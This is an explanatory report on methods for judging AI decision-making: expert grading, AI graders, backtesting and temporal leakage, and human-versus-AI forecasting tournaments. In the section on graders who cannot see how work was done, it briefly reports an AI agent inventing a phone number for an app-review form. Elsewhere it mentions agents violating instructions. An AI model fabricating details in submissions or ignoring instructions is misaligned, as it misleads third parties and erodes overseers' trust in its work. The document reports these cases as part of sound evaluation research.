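Pairwise comparison removes the explicit weights, but graders still have their own priorities. If one grader cares most about growth and picks the AI plan, while another cares most about equity and picks the human plan, the recorded disagreement looks the same as one caused by carelessness. Differing priorities may explain some of the disagreement in GDPval, since the graders often considered style, format and relevance as well as correctness. Adding graders would then show which priorities are most common among the experts on the panel. A panel comparing the ministry's two plans could split in the same way, with some graders giving priority to lives saved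 and others to the health gap.

The government could avoid choosing the winner in advance by publishing the threshold instead of the total. It could report that the AI plan is better if growth deserves more than 60 per cent of the weight, which fully summarises these graders' findings and leaves politicians to choose the weight.

A rubric also has to be written before the answers, which is a handicap when part of the task is to come up with options. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes a test in which what is now the UK's AI Security Institute had AI models write laboratory instructions for tasks such as making a petunia resistant to a pesticide without the new gene spreading to other plants. An answer earned a given score out of 10 only if it met all the requirements for that score and every lower one, and a plan needed at least 5 to be considered workable. Two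 answers that missed the same early requirement could both score 2 even if, with that step included, one would have earned 3 and the other 8. The researchers therefore added a second score that gave partial credit. They acknowledge that a valid method missing from the rubric still gets a low mark. If the ministry's rubric gave points for the share of adults screened and the number of clinics opened, a tobacco tax would score close to zero.

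### The pull of a polished document

Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on following instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude won 14 per cent of the time with plain text, 46 per cent with PDFs and 48 per cent with slides. This pattern is consistent with graders rewarding layout, but differences between the jobs that call for each format could also contribute to it.

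GDPval includes a cleaner test of whether appearance affects ratings. The researchers gave GPT-5 a long prompt that told it to convert its files to images, look for cut-off text and overlapping graphics, and avoid odd characters. The share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86 to 64 per cent, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The prompt also told the model to check that it had delivered everything requested, so appearance may not account for the whole gain.

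Whether a preference for good layout is a bias depends on what the rating is meant to measure. A client who orders a slide deck is paying partly for layout, so a grader judging the document should reward it. But the same preference is misleading when the rating is used to judge the programme the document proposes, because a well-designed chart in the case for screening does not make the screening any better at lowering blood pressure. In human work, polish gives some indication of how much care went into the rest, because the same person had to spend time on both. An AI system can format a weak argument as neatly as a strong one in the same few minutes.

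Style can also reveal who or what produced a blinded piece of work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally gave its own name. The researchers left these signs in place because they did not want to alter the work. A ministry could ask an editor to rewrite both plans to a common template before grading, but the editor might improve a plan by clarifying a confused argument, and the ratings would then partly reflect the editor's work.

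### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Testing whether a rating is valid requires carrying out the rated plan. In a blind study, experts judged AI-generated research ideas about language models to be more novel than those of human experts. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then recruited researchers to turn a sample of the ideas from that study into finished projects.

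Each recruit named preferred topics from a list of seven, such as coding or factual accuracy, and received a random idea from one of them. The idea came from either a human expert or an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Recruits could change details such as the dataset but had to keep the core method. Of the 66 who began, 43 finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and submitted their code and a short paper. Then 58 reviewers who did not know where the ideas had come from wrote 181 reviews. The table gives the mean scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

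| | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.91 | 4.73 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 4.40 | 3.90 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.83 | 4.13 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 4.60 | 3.41 | 3.97 |

Before execution, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure, and each difference was statistically significant. After execution, the AI ideas scored lower on every measure, but none of the differences was significant when each idea counted once (p = 0.175 for the overall score). The difference in overall score is significant if all 181 reviews count as separate data points, but this overstates the evidence because the four or five reviews of each paper all concern the same idea and the same researcher's work.

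The evidence that scores fell further for the AI ideas is much stronger. Their overall score dropped by 1.98 points, compared with 0.63 for the human ideas, a gap that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.004). On effectiveness, the experts' ratings of the proposals were almost exactly right on average for the human ideas but nearly two points too high for the AI ideas. A funder choosing between the two sources from the first ratings would have confidently picked the AI ideas, with no measurable benefit.

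The first ratings also poorly predicted how individual ideas would score after execution. The two scores correlated only weakly in most cases, and for the AI ideas the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. This is more worrying for the ministry than the difference between the group averages, because it has to choose between two particular plans.

Worse execution of the AI ideas is unlikely to explain a gap of this size. Researchers with human ideas worked longer, an average of 112.6 hours compared with 93.7 for those with AI ideas, but reviewers gave the two groups nearly identical scores for faithfulness to the original idea and for code quality.

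The final measure was still a rating. These reviewers saw experimental results, so they were better informed than people who read only a proposal, but they faced the same difficulties as the NeurIPS committees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and a current model might propose ideas that hold up better. Testing this the same way would take about another 4,400 hours of researchers' time, and newer models would probably have replaced the tested one before the reviews were finished.

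### AI research judged by the original authors

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports a smaller test with a more recent model. The research questions came from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so the agents could not have memorised the answers or found them online. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering and wrote two papers. The researchers who had written the original submissions reviewed both papers and rejected them. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result.

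The researchers also read the full record of the agents' work and found recurring failures, including violated instructions. Twelve of the coauthors wrote down their predictions before the experiment, so they cannot claim afterwards to have expected a result they did not predict.

The original authors have spent months on the same question, so polish is less likely to impress them than most people. But they are not neutral, because they have committed themselves to one way of answering it and know which paper is theirs. The NeurIPS committees also reject about three-quarters of what people submit, so a rejection doesn't show that an AI paper is worse than the typical human submission. The two cases show that these agents could do the engineering and still fail to convince specialists, but they are too few to estimate how often that happens.

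### AI systems as graders

Expert grading is slow. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess a GDPval deliverable, compared with 404 minutes to produce one. GPT-5 produced its deliverables about 90 times faster than the professionals did. But if an expert checks every AI deliverable and redoes those that fall short, Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that the work gets done only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. This makes it tempting to have an AI system do the checking too.

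OpenAI built such a grader on GPT-5. It agreed with human experts 65.7 per cent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8 per cent of the time. That five-point gap is larger than it may seem, because random guessing would produce 50 per cent agreement. If experts identify the better deliverable 82 per cent of the time, as in the simple model above, the AI grader does so about 74 per cent of the time. It agreed with the experts less often on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits other evidence that models rate their own answers too highly. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders.

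Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues write in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that developers and analysts now commonly report GDPval results from GDPval-AA, a variant graded by an AI system. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* converts blind pairwise comparisons into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. In June 2026 it ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first, with 1,890 points. An Elo rating measures a model's standing relative to the other entrants, so this score doesn't show how often an expert would prefer the model's work to a professional's.

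Running an AI grader many times makes its scores more stable but not more valid, because repetition doesn't correct leniency. In the petunia test, Pencharz and colleagues ran their grader ten times on each answer and took the median. Experts then checked a small sample of the answers it had passed as feasible, and downgraded more than 70 per cent of them. A common reason was that the rubric required the plan to name the vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant, and the AI grader had accepted a generic description. The models dated from 2024, so newer graders may follow a rubric more strictly. But the experts also applied the rubric to the letter, and the researchers were unsure whether naming the vector affects the chance of success.

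A cheap substitute for an expert panel would be most useful in strategy. In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) had several language models evaluate two sets of 60 business models, one written by an AI system and the other entered by people in a competition. Individual AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but combining evaluations from different language models, prompts and assigned roles produced rankings that resembled those of human experts.

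This is good evidence that many AI judgments together can approximate an expert panel. The experts' ranking was the standard, so the result is not evidence that either the AI or the experts can tell which business will make money. If investors misjudge a certain kind of proposal, as the reviewers in Si and colleagues' study did, an AI system that matches them will make the same mistake.

In some studies, an AI system grades advice from other AI systems and the researchers call the score decision quality. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, gave four models 30 business scenarios and had their advice scored on agreement, actionability, justification and respect for the stated constraints. The scores rose when people first cleared up ambiguities in the request, and respect for constraints improved most.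 This finding is useful for deciding how to ask for advice, but the four criteria would not detect advice that is actionable, well justified and within budget yet still the worse choice.

### Work that graders cannot follow

Graders who see only the finished work can miss problems in how it was done. Kapoor and colleagues had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and submit it for Apple's review. Apple accepted the app, but the agent had invented a phone number for the review form. The researchers learned this by reading the agent's log, since the app itself did not reveal it. They recommend studying single long tasks this closely to complement large tests, and accept that a sample of one cannot give an average. Reading logs also takes time, and an agent that works for weeks may produce more than anyone can read.

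Some work is too large for any expert to check from end to end, such as a simulation of every district in the country that an AI system might use to support the case for clinics. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people check only specific claims of error. Rival AI models look for errors in the answer, and each must back its claim with a "witness", which is evidence that a person can check against a short excerpt. For a mathematical proof, this could be a counterexample to one step. The answer counts as correct if no rival model produces a valid witness within a fixed budget.

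In their version, one model writes a question together with its own answer. The question stays in the test only if no other model can refute that answer or show that the question is badly posed. A second model then answers the question, and the first either accepts the answer or attacks it for an error or for obscurity, meaning that missing steps make the answer impossible to check. Other models judge the attack, and if they are not unanimous, a human decides that single point.

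Because no one has graded the questions for difficulty, Marro and colleagues estimate it from the results:

P(answer survives) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − θ))

where β is the strength of the model that answers and θ the difficulty of the question. When the two are equal, the answer survives half the time, and when β is one unit higher it survives 73 per cent of the time. The researchers tried the method on mathematics with eight models. The scores barely changed when they resampled the data, and they correlated with the results of conventional tests. The rankings also stayed consistent when weaker models took over the human adjudicators' role, which suggests that the judge can be considerably less able than the models under test.

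A verified error proves that an answer is wrong, but critics may miss the errors in a wrong answer if they are too weak or their budget is too small. Critics trained on similar data may also all miss the same error.

The method suits mathematics because one false step can invalidate a proof. Critics of the ministry's two plans could establish that the clinic budget counts the same nurses twice, or that a trial cited in favour of screening excluded people over 70, and an official could check either claim in an afternoon. But a plan can survive such an error. Correcting the nurse count might add 2 per cent to the cost of the clinics and still leave them the better choice. No excerpt from either plan would show which programme will save more lives, and no counterexample can refute a preference for equity over growth. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that subjective evaluation may lack the structure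 their method needs. Counting upheld criticisms could favour the worse plan, because an ambitious proposal with many specific claims gives critics more to attack than a cautious one.

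## Backtesting on past decisions

Expert panels have to judge untried plans, but old decisions already have results. Suppose that in 2014 a health ministry funded a ten-year anti-smoking campaign in schools and turned down a plan to give adults free nicotine patches. Today an evaluator could give an AI system the papers the minister had in 2014 and ask how likely the campaign was to cut smoking among 18-year-olds by a quarter within ten years. The evaluator could score the answer immediately, because the 2024 smoking survey is already out.

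In a backtest, the evaluator picks a past date, restricts the system to what people knew then, asks for a judgment and scores it against what followed. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) consider it ideal to ask about future events, but the answers can take months or years to arrive, while those for a backtest are available immediately.

The difficult step is restricting the system to what people knew at the time. Information from after the date of the decision can reach it in several ways, a problem researchers call temporal leakage. The scores don't show whether a system reasoned well or had picked up the answer.

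### Questions that give away their own answers

In 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" was a reasonable question to ask a forecaster. An evaluator running a backtest in 2025 might include it, since the answer is known to be no. But a system that knows it is being tested in 2025 can answer correctly without knowing anything about the Queen's health. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so "no" is the only answer that could have been confirmed by 2025.

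Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. They found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10 per cent in another, had settled early in this way and needed no forecasting. They suggest keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been checked by the time of the test.

Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related problem, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One such question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so the answer is almost certainly yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions of this kind and gave it no news. It picked the right answer out of four up to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing,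 so it had presumably learned from how the questions were written.

An evaluator could make the same mistake with old government programmes by including only those with a published ten-year evaluation. This leaves out every programme that a minister cancelled in year three. A system that detects this selection rule can infer that the anti-smoking campaign lasted ten years, which is evidence that it was not a disaster.

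### Search results shaped by later events

Forecasting systems usually search the web, so evaluators set the search engine to return only pages from before the chosen date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only after the Covid-19 pandemic began. Even if every page returned is old, the ranking may reflect what people became interested in later.

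Paleka and colleagues give examples of this leak but no rate. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues measured it in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), using 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They collected about 100 pages per question through Google's date filter and had a language model rate each page for information from after the cutoff date. For 71 per cent of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue from after that date, and for 41 per cent at least one page gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81 and 55 per cent. Many of the pages were old but had newer parts, such as a 2016 article with a sidebar about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023.

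El Lahib and colleagues measured how leaks affected scores on 93 yes-or-no questions for which at least one page revealed the answer. A model that saw only pages without leaks had an average Brier score of 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 it would have earned by always answering 50 per cent. When it saw the pages with major leaks, its score improved to 0.108. The average effect over all 393 questions would probably be smaller, because these 93 had the worst leaks. Leakage was also more common when the search cutoff was earlier. About 46 per cent of pages contained information from after the cutoff when it was in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27 per cent when it was in 2025. The share would probably be even higher for a cutoff in 2014.

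Extra filters remove much of this leakage. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) used a second AI model to read each search result before the forecasting model saw it and discard any that contained later information. An audit found leakage in 1.37 per cent of the remaining results.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, checked the forecaster's reasons as well as its sources. They split each explanation into single claims, looked up when each claim first became public, and weighted the claim by how much it moved the forecast. To isolate the effect of search, they used questions settled after all three models had finished training. With an ordinary date filter, 16.7 to 18.5 per cent of the weighted reasoning still relied on later information. When a supervising program removed the late claims and had the forecast redone, the share fell to 2.7 to 4.2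 per cent.

Filtering can also make a system look better than it is. Paleka and colleagues point out that a page updated after an event may originally have supported the opposite outcome. Discarding that page removes evidence that would have misled a forecaster at the time. Later events can also affect how a search engine ranks the remaining pages, and filtering doesn't correct this. The safest source is therefore an archive of pages saved at the time, searched with a method that has not learned from later events.

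### Unreliable training cutoffs

Even without a search engine, a language model retains some of the text it was trained on. Developers publish a training cutoff, the date at which that text is supposed to end, and evaluators often assume that the model contains no later information.

A version of GPT-4o released in August 2024 had a stated training cutoff of October 2023. Asked when President Biden met President Xi in 2023, it answered that it had no record of a meeting. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, which officials had announced a week before the meeting. They acknowledge that the model may have guessed the date, because newspapers were already discussing the visit in October. They do not estimate how often stated cutoffs are wrong. But developers publish these dates to warn users about stale answers, not to support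 experiments, and the dates may not cover material added later, such as users' ratings of answers.

A model can't have learned from events after its release, so Paleka and colleagues treat the release date as a strict cutoff. This leaves only the most recent months for testing, and events in so short a period often share causes. Suppose many questions depend on one election that either of two parties is equally likely to win. Each event has a two-thirds chance of happening if the first party wins and a one-third chance if it loses. A forecaster who answers 50 per cent to everything has an average Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. One who assumes the first party will win and answers 67 per cent averages 0.22 if it does and 0.33 if it doesn't. The second forecaster's score is worse on average but better half the time, so the top system in a large field may just have assumed the right winner.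 Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate past dates.

For a decision made in 2014, a model's exact training cutoff hardly matters, because every leading model has been trained on a decade of later text. Ma and colleagues cite studies in which telling a model to answer as if it were an earlier year did not reliably limit it to what it would have known then.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal the leak

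If evaluators cannot prevent leakage, they might at least measure it. The usual check is to compare a model's scores on questions settled before its cutoff with its scores on later ones. A model that does much better on the earlier questions has supposedly memorised some answers.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, applied this check to five leading models, using questions that were settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the answers could not have been in the training data. They split the questions into an older and a newer half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the older half, by as much as 0.061 on a measure based on the Brier score. An evaluator using the standard check would have wrongly concluded that all four had seen the answers in training.

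The cause was legitimate knowledge of conditions near the cutoff. Training data that ends in August is more informative about September than about the following spring, so a model's forecasts get worse with distance from the cutoff even if it has memorised no outcomes. Leakage produces the same pattern, and forecasts and outcomes alone can't distinguish the two effects. Similar scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a backtest is free of leakage either.

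Suppose a model's average Brier score on questions from before its cutoff is 0.15. Its score without leakage could be anywhere from 0.15, if it remembered nothing, to 1, the worst possible, if it relied entirely on memory. Leakage may therefore have improved the score by anything from 0 to 0.85. This is partial identification, as with the bail records, so adding questions would not narrow the range.

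### How a small leak distorts the score

To work out which questions leakage affects most, Zhang and Stadie assume that a memory pulls the forecast part of the way from its honest value towards the truth:

P = (1 − w)P₀ + wY

Here P₀ is the honest forecast, Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and w is the strength of the pull, from 0 for no memory to 1 for complete memorisation. The error that remains is (1 − w) times the honest error. The Brier score squares the error, so it becomes (1 − w)² times the honest score b₀, and the improvement due to leakage is

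b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀w(2 − w)

Suppose an event happened, and a forecaster who didn't know the outcome would have given it a 40 per cent chance. The Brier score for that forecast is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If a model's memory of the outcome moves its forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.7, the score falls to (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. This improvement of 0.27 is 75 per cent of the 0.36 that complete memorisation would have gained. Moving the forecast only 30 per cent of the way to the truth gives 51 per cent of that gain. A model would therefore benefit from even a vague association between the anti-smoking campaign and success, without remembering the outcome clearly.

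The formula also implies that leakage matters most when the outcome was a surprise. If the forecast without leakage was already 0.9 and the event happened, remembering the outcome could improve the score by only 0.01. This is a problem for testing strategic judgment, because the past decisions most worth studying are often those that surprised the experts, and people have written a great deal about them since.

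Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by deliberately leaking outcomes into a model's training data. They trained two copies of the model on the same 95 million tokens (words or pieces of words), including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, except that they removed the outcomes from the second copy's documents. A single document per question improved the first copy's average score by about 0.01 compared with the second, and 64 documents, the highest number tested, improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the improvement ranged from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted this pattern fairly well but overstated the gain on the hardest questions. It also does not allow for misleading memories, such as an early news report that turned out to be wrong.

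### Measuring leakage with a cutoff or a clean model

Scores alone aren't enough to measure leakage, but one way to measure it is to use a reliable training cutoff as well. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as events get further from the cutoff, whereas memory of outcomes stops there, so the size of any jump in the model's average error at the cutoff measures the leakage.

This works only if the published cutoff date is right and nothing else makes the error jump at the same point. It measures leakage only for questions settled close to the cutoff, and it can miss some of that leakage. For example, if an event was practically settled a month before its official date, the training data may contain the answer to a question that counts as clean, which makes the jump smaller.

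The alternative is to use a control, a second model whose training ended before any of the questions were settled. Suppose the model under test has a Brier score of 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, while the control goes from 0.19 to 0.22 on the same questions. The control can't have memorised the answers, so its rise of 0.03 shows how much harder the later questions were. The tested model's score rose by 0.05, so the remaining 0.02 is leakage, and its score on the earlier questions would be 0.17 without it.

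The control doesn't have to be as good as the model under test, but its scores must change with the date of the questions in the same way as the tested model's would without leakage. Nobody can fully check this, because the tested model's leak-free scores on the earlier questions are unknown. A weak control exaggerates the leak, because it knows too little about recent events to do better on the questions nearest its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in Qwen3.5 when they used GPT-5 as the control, but the estimate rose to 0.055 when they deliberately used the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo.

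With GPT-5 as the control, they found no significant leakage in any of five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check. But these tests could reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.05 to 0.10, as large as the effect of planting 64 documents per question, so they could easily have missed smaller leaks. They did find a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff when they compared its forecasts with those that related models had made before the events. But only 60 of the questions in that comparison were from before the cutoff, and in the experiment with the planted leak, the jump was about twice the true average improvement. The 0.078 figure is therefore better evidence that some leakage occurred than of how much.

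Neither method helps much with the ministry's 2014 decision. The jump at a cutoff in 2025 or 2026 gives no estimate of how much a model remembers about a campaign that began more than a decade earlier. A clean control would need a training cutoff no later than 2014, when no developer had a capable language model.

### Models trained only on old text

Researchers have begun to build such models by training them only on text from before a chosen date. For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) covered the same years with larger models, which have 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each model learns only from text collected before its cutoff, so it can't have memorized later events.

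Models trained with a date limit are less capable than ordinary models. On seven tests of common sense and language understanding, the 2024 model by Kelly and colleagues averaged 58.1 per cent, compared with 69.2 per cent for Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of similar size. The two scored almost the same on a test of everyday physical reasoning (78.9 and 80.0 per cent), but the date-limited model did much worse on easy school science questions (54.4 and 81.8 per cent). Kelly and colleagues argue that most of the gap comes from the size of the models and the amount of training text, not from the date limit itself.

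The results of Yan and colleagues support this to some extent. Their 2013 model averaged 39.4 per cent over seven tests and their 2024 model 41.8 per cent, so leaving out eleven years of text lowered the score only slightly. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, their models scored 23 to 24 per cent, when guessing among four options would give 25 per cent. Ordinary models of similar size did little better. Models this small are bad at such questions, and nobody would use one to choose a national prevention programme.

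These models are more useful for measuring leakage. Yan and colleagues used theirs to classify 61,290 daily news headlines about companies as good, bad or neutral for the share price. When they gave each year's headlines to a model trained only on earlier text, a one-standard-deviation rise in its rating was followed by a return 0.28 percentage points higher the next day. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, including those from years it had already read about, the figure was 0.33. A trader who relied on the second backtest would have overestimated profits because of the model's hindsight.

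*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of its date-limited models as a conservative lower bound on forecast accuracy. If a weak model with no knowledge of the future predicts something well, at least that much was predictable at the time. But if it predicts badly, a stronger model might still have succeeded.

Going further back makes the loss much larger, because less text survives. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. The model answered 43.3 per cent of the easy science questions correctly, compared with 77.4 per cent for a modern model about half its size. Some of this gap comes from the questions' unfamiliar modern wording and content, not weaker reasoning.

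Collections of old text can also contain later information. Scanned books carry library stamps, catalogue entries and notes by later editors, and developers often use a modern AI system to teach an old-text model how to hold a conversation. Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on text from before 1931, could still name the American president in 1936, as Luo and colleagues report. Its developers write in *Introducing talkie* that it predicts descriptions of events after its cutoff less well than descriptions of earlier events, so it seems to lack most information about later events. They have also released a model with the same design and amount of training computation, but trained on modern text, according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. Comparing the two can show how much of talkie's weaker performance comes from the old text and how much from the size of the model.

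A date-limited model also differs from the system the ministry would use. If a small model from 2014 judged the anti-smoking campaign well, that would not show that a leading model from 2026 can judge screening and clinics.

### People know how history went too

Even with a date-limited model as capable as today's best systems, an evaluator would need people to compare it with. A public-health specialist asked to judge the campaign as if it were 2014 can't forget that vaping later spread among teenagers. Hindsight also makes events seem more predictable than they were, so the specialist may sincerely believe that she would have predicted it. The evaluator could look for people who don't know what happened, but they would probably also know less about public health.

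Disguising the case might help both sides. Zhang and Stadie note that researchers have removed names from financial news for this purpose. Hiding which company a headline is about is easier than hiding which country a health policy comes from, because the details an adviser needs, such as the tobacco tax, population size and how schools are run, may also identify the country.

The ministry staff's written advice from 2014 is free of hindsight. But the staff had also spoken to head teachers and regional officials, and much of what they heard is missing from the file. The staff and the AI would therefore each have information the other lacked, as in the studies that Grove and Meehl excluded.

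The AI system may also have read what people predicted. Many test questions come from websites where forecasters publish their probabilities, sometimes for years. On Manifold, for example, people began betting in May 2023 on whether an AI system would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that repeats such odds will match the human forecasters without any forecasting skill. Paleka and colleagues suggest showing the model the crowd's forecast and measuring how much the model improves on it. This requires a crowd forecast, but few people outside a ministry publish probabilities about its programmes.

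Hindsight can also affect the choice of documents. Someone assembling the 2014 papers today knows which warning was right, and may include it while leaving out forty reports that turned out not to matter. The case would then be easier for both the AI system and the human judges than it was for the minister. If the ministry kept the whole archive, giving them all of it would avoid this problem.

### Past decisions have only one recorded result

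The 2024 survey can settle the forecast that the campaign would cut smoking by a quarter. But it provides only half the evidence needed to judge the ministry's decision to choose the campaign over the patches, because the ministry never handed out the patches.

Suppose an evaluator finds 40 past decisions in which a ministry chose between programmes, and an AI system with no knowledge of later events agrees with the ministry on 28 of them. Only the other 12 could show which of the two decides better, and the records for those cover only the programme the ministry chose. Even if 8 of those 12 programmes missed their targets, the evaluator couldn't conclude that the AI system was right eight times, because the options it preferred might have missed by more. The rate of agreement with the ministry is no better as a measure, because a system that copied every past decision, including the mistakes,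 would score 100 per cent.

Backtests of trading decisions are an exception because an investor can look up what the rejected option would have earned. In the share-price test by Yan and colleagues, every company had a market price, including those the portfolio did not buy, and a small purchase would hardly have changed those prices. The ministry has no record of what the patches would have achieved, so a backtest can score its advisers' predictions about the campaign but not whether they were right to prefer it.

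## Forecasting scores and long delays

An evaluator can rule out leakage by asking about events that have not happened yet. Suppose the health ministry asks its staff and an AI system today how likely it is that at least 60 per cent of invited adults will attend blood-pressure screening next quarter. Neither can have read the answer, and the ministry can score both forecasts in three months. Live forecasting tournaments prevent leakage in the same way. Metaculus (2026) makes this point about its own contests, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, makes it about ForecastBench, the other main comparison of human and AI forecasters.

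A live tournament can also meet Meehl's three conditions (the same cases, the same information and an independent result). But the organisers have to wait for that result, so they mostly ask about events in the next few months.

### Professionals against bots

From January to April 2026, 173 bots (AI forecasting systems) competed on 297 Metaculus questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so the bots could not copy them. Metaculus then combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and those of ten bots into another, usually by taking the median. It chose the ten bots by their results on the other questions, so luck on the 99 shared questions could not affect which bots made the team.

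For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score against the professionals is

100 × ln(b/h)

where b is the probability the bots gave to what actually happened and h is the probability the professionals gave it. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. In spring 2026 the bots averaged −1.25, the score for giving 49.4 per cent to an outcome that the professionals gave 50 per cent. Their average in the second quarter of 2025 was −20.03, which corresponds to 41 per cent.

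| Season | Bot team's average score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The 95 per cent interval for the spring score runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the true difference could be a modest lead for the professionals or a smaller one for the bots. It is very unlikely to be as large as in 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap so small that two equally good teams would finish at least that far apart about 94 per cent of the time.

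The professionals did better on 64 per cent of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numeric questions and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Only 21 questions were numeric, so this pattern may not last.

An AI system has also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that bots took first, second and fifth place on 5 September 2026. The winning bot's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the cup covers only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, calls recent tournament successes "more like exhibition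 results than stringent head-to-head competitions". The matches between the two Metaculus teams are better evidence, and they suggest that AI and human forecasters are nearly equal.

### ForecastBench and its 2024 baseline

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which has 500 questions in each round. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices and records of armed conflict. The rest are "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. FRI compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who were among the most accurate in earlier tournaments.

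In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to decide the final probability. If this system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41 per cent of the time. For the submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14 to 16 per cent. The lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't prove equal accuracy, and the institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

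The superforecasters and these systems answered different sets of questions. Thirty-nine superforecasters gave forecasts once, in July 2024, so FRI has to estimate how they would compare on later questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, explains the method for market questions. FRI subtracts the market's Brier score from each forecaster's score on the same question. On the 57 market questions from 2024 since settled, the superforecasters averaged 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's is −0.0220, on different and mostly later questions. Lower is better, so Cassi beat the market by slightly more than the superforecasters did.

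This comparison is fair only if beating the market by a given margin was equally hard in both periods. If traders have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because many of them now use AI, Cassi's lead is more impressive than it looks. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters happened to get questions where the market was easier to beat. Correcting for this changed their score by only 0.0006.

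Human forecasters now use AI for research, according to Hindustan Times, so the superforecasters of 2026 may also be better than those of 2024. FRI acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026. No results from that round appear to be public yet.

### Help from the market price

ForecastBench shows everyone who answers its market questions, human or AI, the market's probability from ten days before the forecast is due, so a forecaster could do well by copying it. On ForecastBench's index, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 50. Dominus calculates that copying the market's probability would score 70.9. On market questions, the superforecasters score 75.6 and Cassi scores 76.6.

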